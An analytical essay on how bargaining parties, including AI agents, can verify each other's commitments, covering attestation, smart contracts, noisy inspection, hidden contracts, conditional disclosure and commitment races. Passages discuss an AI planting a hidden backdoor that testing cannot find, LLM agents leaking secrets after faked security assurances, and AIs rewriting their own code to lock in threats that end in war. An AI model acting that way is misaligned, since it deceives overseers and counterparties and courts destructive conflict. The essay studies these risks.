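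B needs a proof that covers every demand it might have made. A proof about only the commitment B actually made doesn't show how A's program would respond to any other, so in the earlier example A could truthfully prove that its program demands 80 from a B that asks for 20. B also needs some link between the program and the resources, because A can prove things about a program it never intends to use. One such link is a contract that releases money only when it receives a valid proof.

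The computation required has limited these proofs. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that the proofs could cover neural networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at 10 to 20 times the computation needed to run the model. That figure is old, but current language models are also much larger than GPT-2.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that can hold money and that many computers on a blockchain run and check together. Anyone can read the code, the network runs exactly that code, and the author can't take the money back unless the code allows it. A smart contract therefore does much of what a joint agent would do for parties whose stakes are digital.

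Some smart contracts let their author replace them with a new version, so B has to read the upgrade rules as carefully as the terms. Even a contract without such rules can be undone if enough of the network agrees, as happened after the DAO theft. That would take too much effort for most bargains, so B can treat such a contract as irrevocable, except perhaps when a very large sum is at stake.

A contract also has no direct access to information outside the blockchain. If A must deliver a machine before being paid, someone has to report the delivery to the contract, so B must again trust an oracle. The operators who add messages to the blockchain have some power over the bargain too. Sun and colleagues describe how these operators can read pending messages, work out the result, and insert their own messages just before or after. They can also leave messages out, so a commitment that B sent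 in time may arrive late or not at all.

### Auditors and arbitrators

The parties can also use an outside auditor, who can read A's program without showing it to B and can examine things no program contains, such as A's accounts and warehouses. Auditing is the only one of these tools that directly addresses what else A might own, although even a good auditor can only report having found nothing else.

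Sun and colleagues point out that if agents let a mediator vouch for their private programs, the mediator can take bribes to misreport them. It runs little risk because no single agent has the evidence to expose it. An auditor with a reputation to protect has more to lose, but in a large enough bargain, a bribe could still be worth more to it than its reputation.

Leskelä considers a more ambitious version, in which several AI systems that can't understand each other jointly build a much more capable arbitrator whose only task is to judge whether their commitments are sincere. If the systems have similar abilities and all watch the work, none of them could easily bias the arbitrator. But it might require a lot of resources, and its greater ability may not be enough to judge sincerity. Human researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they have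 mapped its wiring. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on each system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour, much as people do.

Using trust that already exists takes less work. Suppose A and C can't read each other, but both can verify B, perhaps because A shares many components with B and C has a long history with B. Then B can vouch for each to the other, though this works only as long as B is honest.

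Leskelä also notes that when commitments are hard to verify, cooperation has an advantage over threats. Two parties who both expect to gain from a deal will share the work of checking it, but the target of a threat has no reason to help an extortionist prove that the threat is real, and may refuse to listen. Simple destructive devices are an exception, because the target can understand them at a glance.

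### Trained neural networks

Most of these tools require a commitment to be written down somewhere. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, so there is no line such as "demand 50" for B to check. Attestation can show B which network A is running, but the hash must also cover the network's instructions, because the same network may bargain quite differently under different instructions. Even after verifying both, B still doesn't know what the network will do.

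Testing helps with ordinary behaviour but not much with deliberate deception. *Proof of Collusion* warns that an AI could give itself a backdoor, a hidden response to a rare trigger, that no feasible amount of computation would find. It proposes letting the other party retrain the AI in encrypted form, to remove any backdoor without exposing how the AI works. This is speculative, and the essay says its arguments are not watertight. One commenter expected formal verification of neural networks to be extremely hard and to arrive only after the most dangerous period of AI development.

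Leskelä thought that independently trained AI systems might be worse than people at showing that they are sincere, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to reading each other. But AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read if that won them better deals. Splitting a system into simpler modules could help, but the system might still use a trustworthy module for an untrustworthy purpose.

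For now it is more practical to verify what surrounds the network. The network can negotiate while a short program that both sides have checked holds the money and carries out the terms, as in the wallet design. B then needs to know only what the network is able to do, not its goals. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that AIs might commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. That solves the problem if the subagent is a simple program, but if it is another neural network, B can read its instructions and still has to find out whether it will follow them.

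AI agents also have to act as inspectors, and experiments suggest that they may be unreliable in that role. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play an inventor's agent, of the kind Stephenson and colleagues imagined, and answer an investor's questions. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 to 1. These are the averages:

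| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Share of the invention revealed |
|---|---|
| They are not secure | 0.30 |
| They are secure, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| They are secure, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| They are secure, but an attestation check failed | 0.09 |

Every model revealed less after a failed check. After a passed check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o and two other models revealed less than when they were only told they were secure. Stronger models released since then may do better.

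The models may have been right to give a passed check so little weight. The "attestation" was only a tool that returned true or false, and none of the models was running in secure hardware. Anyone who controls what a model reads could fake that answer. It is more worrying that an unsupported assurance raised disclosure by almost half. B would do better to have ordinary software verify the signature and compare the hashes before its agent enters the negotiation.

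## Partial inspection: noise, secret side deals and private information

Suppose B can check A's commitment with a test that gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred. In theory, even an error this small, or any smaller one, can make the commitment worthless.

### Tests that are sometimes wrong

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, use an example with two firms that sell the same product. A chooses between normal and large output, and B between normal and small. These are the payoffs, with A's first:

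| | B produces the normal amount | B produces a small amount |
|---|---|---|
| **A produces the normal amount** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **A produces a large amount** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If they choose at the same time, A does better with normal output whatever B does, so both produce the normal amount and get 6 each. If A binds itself to large output and B sees the commitment, B's best reply is small output, and A gets 7.

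Now let B's test misreport A's output 1 per cent of the time, and suppose that A still always chooses large output.

1. B expects large output with certainty, because that is A's equilibrium strategy.
2. If the test reports normal output, B concludes that the test is wrong.
3. B therefore produces a small amount whatever the test reports.
4. A can now switch to normal output and get 10 instead of 7.

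So A's commitment to large output is not an equilibrium. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to produce the normal amount, as if B had no test. Bagwell (1995) proved this for a broad class of games in *Commitment and observability in games*. The result holds even if the test is wrong only one time in a million, as long as every report is possible whatever A has done.

As with Bob's robot, a small cost of looking has the same effect, because B won't bear it to learn what it already expects. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) showed that in many standard games, even a small cost leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the first mover's action were invisible.

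Noise has a different effect in a bargain, where it can stop a commitment from settling who gives way. In the game of chicken, the outcome in which A drives on and B swerves is an equilibrium even without a commitment, so noise can't remove it. But with noise, the opposite outcome is also an equilibrium. If B is sure that A will swerve, B dismisses a report that A is going too fast to stop, and A, knowing this, swerves.

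### Why the value usually survives

Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise and, when the noise is small, the outcome is close to that under perfect observation.

In the example with a 1 per cent error, A chooses large output about 99.5 per cent of the time. B produces a small amount whenever the test indicates large output, and also about 24 per cent of the time when it indicates normal output. Because A occasionally chooses normal output, B has a reason to act on the test result, which in turn gives A a reason to choose large output almost always. A's expected payoff is about 6.98, just short of the full 7, and is still about 6.73 with a 10 per cent error.

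The game has three equilibria. Bagwell's gives A 6, one randomised equilibrium gives it close to 7, and another gives it about 6.03. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one close to 7. But Oechssler and Schlag (2000), cited by Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, found that almost all the learning processes they studied led to Bagwell's outcome. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to larger groups. It showed that, except when payoffs take special values, at least one of the reasonable outcomes under perfect observation survives a little noise.

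Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make a simpler objection, which seems the stronger one. In Bagwell's model, B is so certain of what A will do that no evidence can change its mind, but real parties are rarely that certain. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A will choose normal output for reasons of its own. If the test then reports normal output, the report is right about 84 per cent of the time, so B should act on it. Because the test now affects what B does, large output is again A's better choice. Maggi (1999) studied a first mover with private information of this kind in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, and found that commitment regains most of its value even without randomisation.

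Experiments also support the replies. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. In each version, 20 first movers chose between the committing action and the one Bagwell's result predicts. When the second mover had a 1 per cent chance of getting a false report, the number who committed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With a 10 per cent chance, it rose from 7 to 14. The first-round figure of 7 suggests that noticeable noise discourages people at first, but they soon learned that second movers mostly believed the reports.

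The type of error matters more than its frequency. Suppose B's test never gives a false report but sometimes gives none, and A doesn't know in advance which will happen. Let p be the probability that B sees A's output. If B sees nothing, it assumes large output and produces a small amount. A gets 7 by keeping to large output. By switching to normal output it gets 6 if B sees the change and 10 if B doesn't, so it keeps its commitment when

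6p + 10(1 − p) ≤ 7,

that is, when p is at least three quarters. Even without randomisation, then, A's commitment survives a 25 per cent chance that B sees nothing, although a 1 per cent chance of a false report would have destroyed it. Below two thirds, A gives up on commitment and produces the normal amount. In between, A randomises, and its expected payoff rises steadily from 6 to 7.

Here, by contrast, B never has a reason to disbelieve what it sees. A signed attestation comes close to this, because a valid signature is hard to fake and B learns little from a missing one. An auditor's estimate of how firmly A seems committed is more like Bagwell's test.

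### Contracts that B cannot see

B may also read A's commitment correctly and still not know about an agreement between A and somebody else, usually a delegate. Suppose B can offer A either 20 or 80 of the 100 units. A sends a delegate, who earns a fee of 5 units for refusing 20 or accepting 80, and nothing otherwise. If B can read the contract and nobody can change it, B offers 80, because the delegate would refuse 20. A keeps 75 after paying the fee.

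If the contract is secret, B's offer can't depend on its terms. A will therefore take the offer as given and choose a contract that makes the delegate do what is best for A, so the delegate acts as A would have acted in person. Katz (1991) concluded in *Game-Playing Agents* that under certain conditions unobservable contracts do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes.

Katz's conditions are that some contract fully solves the ordinary problems of employing a delegate, and that A and the delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most cases. For example, A may have to pay a commission to get its delegate to work hard. B can then predict, even without seeing the contract, that the commission will affect how the delegate bargains.

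The result also leaves room for commitment through a secret contract. An agreement on 80 is a Nash equilibrium even without a delegate, since B may offer 80 because it expects A to refuse 20. But A would not refuse 20 when bargaining in person. A delegate with the right contract would refuse it, so a secret contract can make the threat genuine, provided B believes that A has signed one.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that B often should believe it. In their model, B can't see the contract but can see that A has hired a delegate. Hiring costs money, and A would gain nothing by paying a delegate to accept 20, since A could accept 20 for free. B can therefore infer that the contract is tough. This reasoning may help explain why delegates with hidden contracts still made a difference in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment. It is less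 convincing if A might have hired the delegate for another reason, such as lack of time.

### Contracts that A can rewrite

Koçkesen and Ok assume that A and its delegate can't change the contract once bargaining begins. If they can, even a contract that B has read may be worthless. Suppose B reads the delegate's contract and offers 20 anyway. If the delegate refuses, A gets nothing and owes the 5-unit fee. A can instead offer the delegate 6 units to accept. A then keeps 14, the delegate earns 1 more than it would by refusing, and B gets 80. B can foresee this, so it offers 20.

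Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why this problem is general. A contract helps A only by committing it to do something that would hurt both A and its partner if A had to do it. If that happens, the two have a reason to rewrite the contract, and if nothing stops them from doing so, the contract has no effect.

But something may get in their way. Gerratana and Koçkesen study a partner who can't see what the opponent has done. The following version of their example uses the 100 units. A bargains in person, but has a contract with an outsider, C, who never learns what B offered. A pays C 5 units if it accepts B's offer, and C pays A 16 units if it refuses. A's payoffs are then:

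| | A accepts | A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **B offers 20** | 15 | 16 |
| **B offers 80** | 75 | 16 |

A will refuse 20 and accept 80, so B should offer 80. Suppose B offers 20 anyway, hoping that A and C will cancel their contract. Both would gain from cancelling, since A would get 20 instead of 16 and C would avoid paying 16. But when A asks C to cancel, C can't tell whether B really offered 20, because A would also claim this after an offer of 80 to save the 5 units. C expects that B offered 80, so it turns A down. A's commitment therefore holds, and A refuses the 20.

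The commitment holds only because C doesn't know about the offer. If A could show it to C, they would cancel the contract. C must also be unable to verify the offer later, or the contract could take it into account. So A's dealings with B should be visible to B but hidden from C. If A publishes everything to look trustworthy, it may destroy its own commitment.

A partner's ignorance doesn't always protect the commitment. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's games, the two players mainly want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and renegotiation leaves the contract with no effect. They also describe other obstacles that can protect a commitment. In a 1988 model by Dewatripont, a firm signs a contract with a labour union to discourage a competitor from entering its market. By the time they could renegotiate, the firm has learned something about its own position that the union doesn't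 know, so they can't easily agree on new terms. In a model by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo, A and its partner can't freely transfer value to each other, which makes it harder to compensate whichever of them would lose from a change.

Before relying on A's contract, B should therefore find out who could release A from it, what that party will know when A asks to be released, and whether A could pay for the release. Schelling's house seller exploited the same weakness when he paid the buyer's betting partner to cancel the bet.

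### Strength and costs that a commitment doesn't show

A may know exactly what B is bound to do and still not know how much B would lose if they failed to agree. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon argued that because war is costly, there are nearly always settlements that both states would prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational states might miss them. One is that a state can't trust the other to keep to the deal, as when they settle a dispute by lottery and the loser would rather fight. The other is that states have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it.

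*Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) sets out a standard model of how private information leads to war. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100. Each would win a war half the time, and war would cost A 10. It would cost B 10 if B is strong and 30 if B is weak, and only B knows which it is. A makes a single offer, and they fight if B rejects it. A strong B expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so it accepts 40 or more, while a weak B expects 50 − 30 = 20 and accepts 20 or more.

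A can offer 40, which either type accepts, and keep 60. Or it can offer 20. It then keeps 80 if B is weak, but has to fight if B is strong, which is worth 40 to A. If the chance that B is weak is 60 per cent, the lower offer brings A 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 on average. A therefore offers 20, and they go to war 40 per cent of the time, although everybody knows that a peaceful split would be better. In general, A takes the risk when the chance that B is weak exceeds

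(A's cost + strong B's cost) / (A's cost + weak B's cost),

which is one half here.

A strong B can't avoid the war by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say so too in order to get 40 instead of 20. Proving a commitment doesn't help either, because a weak B can bind itself to refuse anything below 40 just as a strong one can.

Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, studied leaders who make public commitments and face punishment at home for backing down. A strong B can distinguish itself from a weak B only by committing to more than 60, the most A would give up to avoid fighting. If committing to 60 or less brought a better offer, a weak B would do the same. But a commitment above 60 leaves no deal that A would accept, so they fight even though A now knows that B is strong.

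Commitments can still reduce the risk of war without revealing anything, because a weak B's bluff can make a low offer less attractive to A. Suppose both types of B commit to at least 30. A's low offer now has to be 30 instead of 20, so it brings A only 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 on average. That is less than the 60 A keeps by offering 40 to everyone, so A makes the safe offer and there is no war.

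Fey and colleagues found that, in their model, A does not demand more after a weak B reveals itself by accepting 20, even if A is free to withdraw an accepted offer. A already chose 20 as the least a weak B would take, so it gains nothing from learning that B is weak.

Private information also obstructs ordinary trade. Suppose an item is worth 40 to its owner and 60 to a buyer, but each knows only their own figure. The owner has a reason to overstate their figure, and the buyer to understate theirs. One way to make both honest is to give each of them the whole gain from trade, so that the buyer pays 40 and the owner receives 60, but then somebody else must supply the missing 20. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when it is uncertain who values the item more, no voluntary way of bargaining can ensure that the parties trade whenever the buyer values it more, unless an outsider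 subsidises it. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the best they can do without a subsidy is trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the owner's.

### Revealing secrets only to those bound not to exploit them

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that parties can make claims about themselves but cannot prove them. Inspection makes proof possible. If a strong B could prove its strength at no cost, and A gave it slightly more than 40 for doing so, every strong B would offer proof. A would then conclude that any B that offered none was weak. This process, which economists call unravelling, can remove the uncertainty completely.

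It fails when the proof also reveals something else. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) adapt an example in which inspectors who assess a country's army also discover its weak point. In the dispute above, suppose that an inspection of B's supplies also shows which of two sites holds its main depot. If A raided the right site, A would gain 10 and B would lose 30. If A raided the wrong site, A would lose 20. Without an inspection, A would have to guess and would expect to lose 5, so it would not attack. After an inspection, it would always attack the depot.

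A strong B that admits inspectors gets 40 in the bargain but then loses 30 to the raid, so it does better to refuse and fight. A weak B also refuses, so A learns nothing from a refusal, and the risk of war stays at 40 per cent.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a conditional commitment that covers what a party reveals as well as what it does. Each party submits a device, which could be a program, that responds to the other's device. Suppose the agreed terms give a strong B 50 and a weak B 25, and rule out a raid. B's device reveals B's strength only if A's device is bound to those terms. If it isn't, B's device reveals nothing and B refuses to settle. A's device likewise offers the terms only to a B whose device reveals the truth. The possible arrangements compare as follows:

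| | A expects | A weak B gets | A strong B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | 64 | 20 | 40 |
| **Inspection without protection** | 82 | −10 | 10 |
| **Conditional disclosure** | 65 | 25 | 50 |

Under conditional disclosure there is no war, and everyone does better than without inspection. A weak B would like to pose as strong and get 50, but the device can only reveal the truth. An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) covered parties that can commit but can't prove private facts, and its agreements must leave no party with a reason to lie. Here, any settlement certain to avoid war would then have to give both types of B the same share. A strong B needs 40, so A could keep at most 60 and would rather gamble on 64.

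The general result is another folk theorem. Conditional disclosure can support any outcome that gives each type of each party at least as much as it could expect if the others minimized its payoff while keeping their private information from it. The proof is like the one for program games, except that the devices also control information. If one party submits a different device, the others reveal nothing to it, but they may share information among themselves to hold it to its minimum payoff.

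Disclosure has to be conditional because a party that has already revealed its secrets is easier to exploit while trying to punish another. Peters and Szentes (2012) earlier proposed devices that disclose unconditionally, which support fewer outcomes for this reason.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each party must be able to verify the other's device and trust that it is really in control. Private facts must be provable, and the parties must share a source of randomness and agree on how likely each type was to begin with. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current institutions nor current AI systems meet these conditions, and they present the result as an ideal to work towards.

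Like the other folk theorems, this one doesn't determine which terms the parties will agree on, and some parties may dislike the whole arrangement. If only 40 per cent of Bs were weak, A would make the safe offer of 40 to every B. A weak B would then lose 15 units by moving to the scheme in the table. The scheme would still be an equilibrium, because A's device could refuse to deal with any B that stayed out, but a weak B would try to prevent its adoption.

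The abstract devices also work only with exact matches, so DiGiovanni and Clifton designed a program that checks what the other program does. It extends Oesterheld's simulating program to any number of parties. The simulations don't multiply forever, because all the programs read the same random numbers at each level and so stop together. Stopping early makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the chance of stopping at each level is 1 per cent and the largest payoff is 100, a party can gain at most about 2 units by submitting something else.

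Showing A the program could also reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect, because the code may contain them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private facts in a separate module, or letting copies of two AI agents inspect each other inside a sealed box, an arrangement much like the inspecting agent in secure hardware.

### When it pays not to look, or not to be seen

B's ability to inspect can make B worse off. In the example with two firms, B gets 6 if A knows that B can't see A's output, and only 2 if A knows that B can. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that B loses not from having the information but because A knows B will have it, and so commits to a large output. If B could look without A suspecting it, B would do at least as well as it would without looking. Extra information never hurts the party that receives it in a zero-sum game, but most bargains aren't zero-sum.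 B may therefore gain by making itself unable to see A's commitment, as long as A knows that B has done so.

The party that commits can also lose. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, consider a leader who can't bind itself to a single action but can rule some actions out. If the leader chooses among commitments to separate, adjoining ranges, such as "below 50" and "50 or more", it does no worse than it would without any power to commit. With other sets of possible commitments, it may get less than the worst it could have expected without that power.

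A party may also want to avoid inspection because it gains from the other side's doubt. If 40 per cent of Bs are weak, a weak B gets 40 when A can't tell weak from strong, and 20 when A can. But refusing inspection protects a weak B only if enough strong Bs are silent too. Suppose that inspection is harmless, that A offers slightly more than 40 to any B that proves it is strong, and that some strong Bs have no way to prove it. A will still offer 40 to a silent B if at least half of the silent Bs are strong, which requires about two thirds of all strong Bs to be unable to prove their strength. If the share is smaller, A treats silence as a sign of weakness and offers 20, and the strong Bs that couldn't prove their strength go to war.

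## Committing before the other side can look

B can end up worse off for having seen A's commitment, as the example of the two firms showed. B may therefore want to fix its own demand before it looks at A's. If A reasons in the same way, both commit without looking, and they discover only when they inspect each other's commitments that their demands are incompatible.

### The commitment race

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a race in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

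1. A and B care only about the consequences of what they do next, and not about how they came to face the choice.
2. Such a party gives in to a credible commitment whenever giving in is better than a clash.
3. It also makes a large demand whenever it expects the other to give in.
4. So if B learns that A is bound to 60 while B is still free, B settles for 40. If A is the one who learns first, A settles for 40.
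5. Each party therefore does better to bind itself before it learns about the other.
6. Neither knows when the other will do so, so each wants to act as early as possible, when it knows least.

Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards because of the second premise and bullies because of the third. The first premise doesn't fit people very well, since many would refuse a bully out of anger. Even a calculating pupil might keep her lunch money if handing it over would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation prevents most everyday disputes from becoming races, but expects races when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little.

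The order in which the parties learn about each other decides the race. If B signs a day after A but hasn't heard that A signed, B loses nothing by being late. A party can also learn by reasoning. If it works out what the other will probably demand, it may then have to adapt to that conclusion, so it has a reason to stop thinking and commit. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either pass a growing pot or take most of it. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would rather stop just before the other does.

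In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end badly, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives the parties equal fractions of the most each could hope to gain. They meet years later and go to war. Even a small difference between the two standards can make the demands incompatible. In the earlier example where B's payoff is the square root of its fraction, if A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A demands about 67 units and B about 38, which is 5 more than the 100 available.

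People are partly safe from such races because they can't bind themselves at will. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily for everyone, she couldn't commit to it. An AI might be able to bind itself by changing its own code, and to prove that it had. In 2019 Kokotajlo wasn't certain that this was a big problem, but by September 2020 considered it one of the most important things to think about.

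### Two demands for 60

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can immediately verify the other's commitment. Suppose verification takes three days and there are 100 units to divide. A locks in a demand for 60 on Monday, and B, which has seen nothing yet, locks in 60 on Tuesday. B learns of A's demand on Thursday, and A learns of B's on Friday. Both get nothing, although B would have taken the remaining 40 if it could have verified A's commitment on Tuesday. Schelling's two correspondents, whose letters crossed in the post, faced the same problem.

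B's decision on Tuesday wasn't necessarily foolish. If two parties that stay free split the units evenly, the payoffs are these, with A's first:

| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Let p be B's estimate of the chance that the two commitments will cross. Locking in is worth 60(1 − p) to B, and waiting is worth 40p + 50(1 − p), so B should lock in if p is below 20 per cent. If both parties put the chance at 10 per cent, each expects 54 units from locking in and 49 from waiting, so both lock in. Their commitments are then certain to cross, even though each party thought this unlikely.

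The fear of committing second makes this worse. If B expects A to commit tomorrow if it hasn't already, waiting is worth only 40 to B, and B should commit now as long as p is below one third.

Better inspection can encourage a race to commit, because a commitment is more worth making when it is easier to verify. Suppose each party recognises a genuine commitment only 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise takes it for a bluff and holds out for 50. Committing to 60 is then worth at most 0.8 × 60 = 48 units to A, so A prefers an even split, and so does B. With perfect inspection, the same commitment is worth 60 against a party that has not yet committed, so each party has a reason to commit first. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes the general point that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and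 so more attractive, though it may also help the parties avoid conflict.

Faster inspection can have the same effect. Suppose B thinks A has a 5 per cent chance of binding itself each day. If inspection takes three days, the commitments cross if A binds itself within three days before or after B does, and the chance of that is about 26 per cent. B then expects about 44 units from locking in, and might prefer to wait in the hope of an even split. If the delay falls to one day, the chance of crossing drops to about 10 per cent and B expects 54 units from locking in, more than it could get by waiting.

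If there were no delay and each party looked for the other's commitment before making its own, commitments could cross only if the parties made them at the same instant. Otherwise, whoever committed first would get 60.

### A phase before the bargain

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) treats looking at the other side's commitment as a choice. It divides a bargain between two AIs into two phases. The second begins once each party knows which single program the other has committed to. The programs then bargain, with each reporting its demand and what it will do if they fail to agree. The phase ends with a division or with incompatible demands.

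The parties make their own decisions in the first phase, where each has three kinds of move. It can commit to a restriction on its program before choosing the program, for example by ruling out anything below 50 units or by leaving its later decisions to a successor. It can open or close the channel through which it learns about the other's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking further or developing better ways to bind itself. Unlike the parties in an ordinary program game, they can commit step by step, and the commitments available to them can change along the way.

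A party might close the channel through which it sees the other's commitments to protect a commitment that it can't make yet. Suppose A wants to use a program that splits evenly with anyone willing to do the same, but can't prove until June that it is running the program. If B knows in April that A is still watching, B may commit to demanding 70 and expect A to adapt. A can discourage this by closing its channel until June and making sure that B knows. In the game of chicken, a driver could similarly put on a blindfold to discourage the opponent from throwing out the steering wheel. But B can close its channel too. Two blindfolded drivers no longer gain by throwing out their steering wheels, but each still has to guess whether the other will swerve.

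DiGiovanni's follow-up essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, describes a second reason not to look. Suppose A has registered its program on a server that both parties trust, and the program can tell whether B consulted the server before choosing its own. A may add a clause that demands more if B did, because B is probably planning to adapt if it looks first. If the program demands 70 when B has looked and 50 when it hasn't, B is certain to get 30 by looking. If B demands 50 without looking, it gets 50 when it has guessed A's program correctly and may get nothing otherwise, so it prefers not to look if it is more than 60 per cent sure of its guess. If A can watch the server, it doesn't need the clause, because it can wait until B has looked and then lock in a high demand.

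B might try to avoid the risk of deadlock with a program that demands 60 but comes down to 40 if the demands clash. A then has a reason to demand 60 from any such program, and B ends up with 40 every time. If B foresees this, it may leave out the concession and accept some risk of deadlock.

The model leaves out reputation, private information, and the choices of the AIs' developers. The first omission matters because Kokotajlo expects reputation to restrain most races. The model therefore applies best to a single encounter with very high stakes.

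### Why the model does not assume equilibrium

If A and B randomise in the 60-unit example, each locks in 20 per cent of the time in the Nash equilibrium, so they deadlock in 4 per cent of bargains. The two parties who each put the chance of crossing at 10 per cent were certain to deadlock. They were not in equilibrium, because either would have done better by waiting, but each made the best choice given its beliefs.

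Economists often justify equilibrium by assuming that the parties will come to predict each other correctly. DiGiovanni objects that a party in a commitment race has a reason to avoid the information that would correct its predictions, because having it might lead to an equilibrium that is worse for that party. B's past behaviour is only a partial substitute for this information, because B may have chosen its earlier demands when less was at stake and has probably changed its view of other parties since then. A also cannot rely on asking what it would do in B's place, because there may be several reasonable ways to approach the problem, and this method works only if B approaches it as A does.

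On this argument, deadlock is possible but not inevitable. Giving up equilibrium also makes the model less predictive, because if almost any beliefs are allowed, it can accommodate almost any outcome. DiGiovanni responds by studying which beliefs are plausible and what follows from them. That seems the right question, but so far it has produced fairly coarse conclusions, such as that B may prefer not to look.

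### Refusing to reward early commitments

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that races to commit first happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. If B answers unfair demands with Yudkowsky's rule of probabilistic refusal, A gains nothing by asking for 60, however early it commits. If A can predict that B will do this, it has no reason to race, so B doesn't need to be faster.

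The literature on these races likens an opponent that can no longer change its demand to a rock with an ultimatum. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that refusing a rock is directed at whoever decided to become one. If parties regularly refuse rocks, fewer will become rocks. This is the best argument for the policy, and it explains why B should sometimes refuse even when it can only lose units by refusing in the present encounter.

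B's refusal still can't deter an A that committed without considering B's policy, or that falsely believed B would yield. DiGiovanni's objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* applies here too, since each party can regard the other's commitment as attempted exploitation that it ought to ignore. The policy also requires B to recognise exploitation, and the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example went to war because they disagreed about what counted as exploitation.

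### Choosing as if nothing had been learned

Updateless decision theory is a more general proposal. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, the beliefs it held before it learned anything about its situation, and follows that policy whatever it learns. In the standard example, someone flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after it has seen heads and knows it will get nothing back.

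In bargaining, this seems to mean that B doesn't need to hurry to bind itself, because when it meets A it can still work out which commitment would have been best to make earlier and act on it. Looking at A's commitment also seems harmless, since B won't give way merely because it has looked.

But the best policy depends on the prior. Suppose B initially thinks that a fraction s of parties will demand 60 whatever B does, and that the rest will ask for 50 if they know B will refuse more. B expects 40 units from yielding to everyone and 50(1 − s) from refusing, so refusing is better if s is below 20 per cent. If B starts with s at 10 per cent, it refuses. Suppose A, also updateless, initially thinks that nine in ten parties will yield to a demand for 60. A expects 54 units from demanding 60 and 50 from asking for half, so it demands 60. When they meet, each sees that the other is one of the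 exceptions, but neither changes course, so both get nothing.

Learning more before settling on a policy would help, but it brings back the race to commit first. A party that commits early may know too little to choose well, while one that waits may learn something that makes it easier to exploit. A party can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything and then deciding which facts to disregard, because that decision would depend on those same facts. DiGiovanni concludes that updatelessness can stop agents from overlooking basic contingencies, but leaves them with an incentive to make their decisions depend less on each other's.

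Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He resolved to become updateless when he first heard of the idea, and later wrote that he was glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

### Commitments that stay tentative

Under another proposal, parties still rush to commit but have time to notice a clash before it becomes final. The proposal relies on a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, with three main rules.

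1. A commitment becomes final only after a fixed period, and its author may withdraw it until then.
2. Before the period ends, the author submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and opens it afterwards.
3. That decision may depend on what happens to commitments that become final earlier, but not on later ones.

Suppose the period is ten days. A publishes a demand for 60 on day 1, and B publishes its own demand for 60 on day 2, before it can verify A's. By day 5 each has verified the other's demand. A seals a decision to keep its demand, and B seals a decision to withdraw its own if A's stands. A's commitment becomes final on day 11 and B's lapses on day 12, so B gets 40 instead of nothing.

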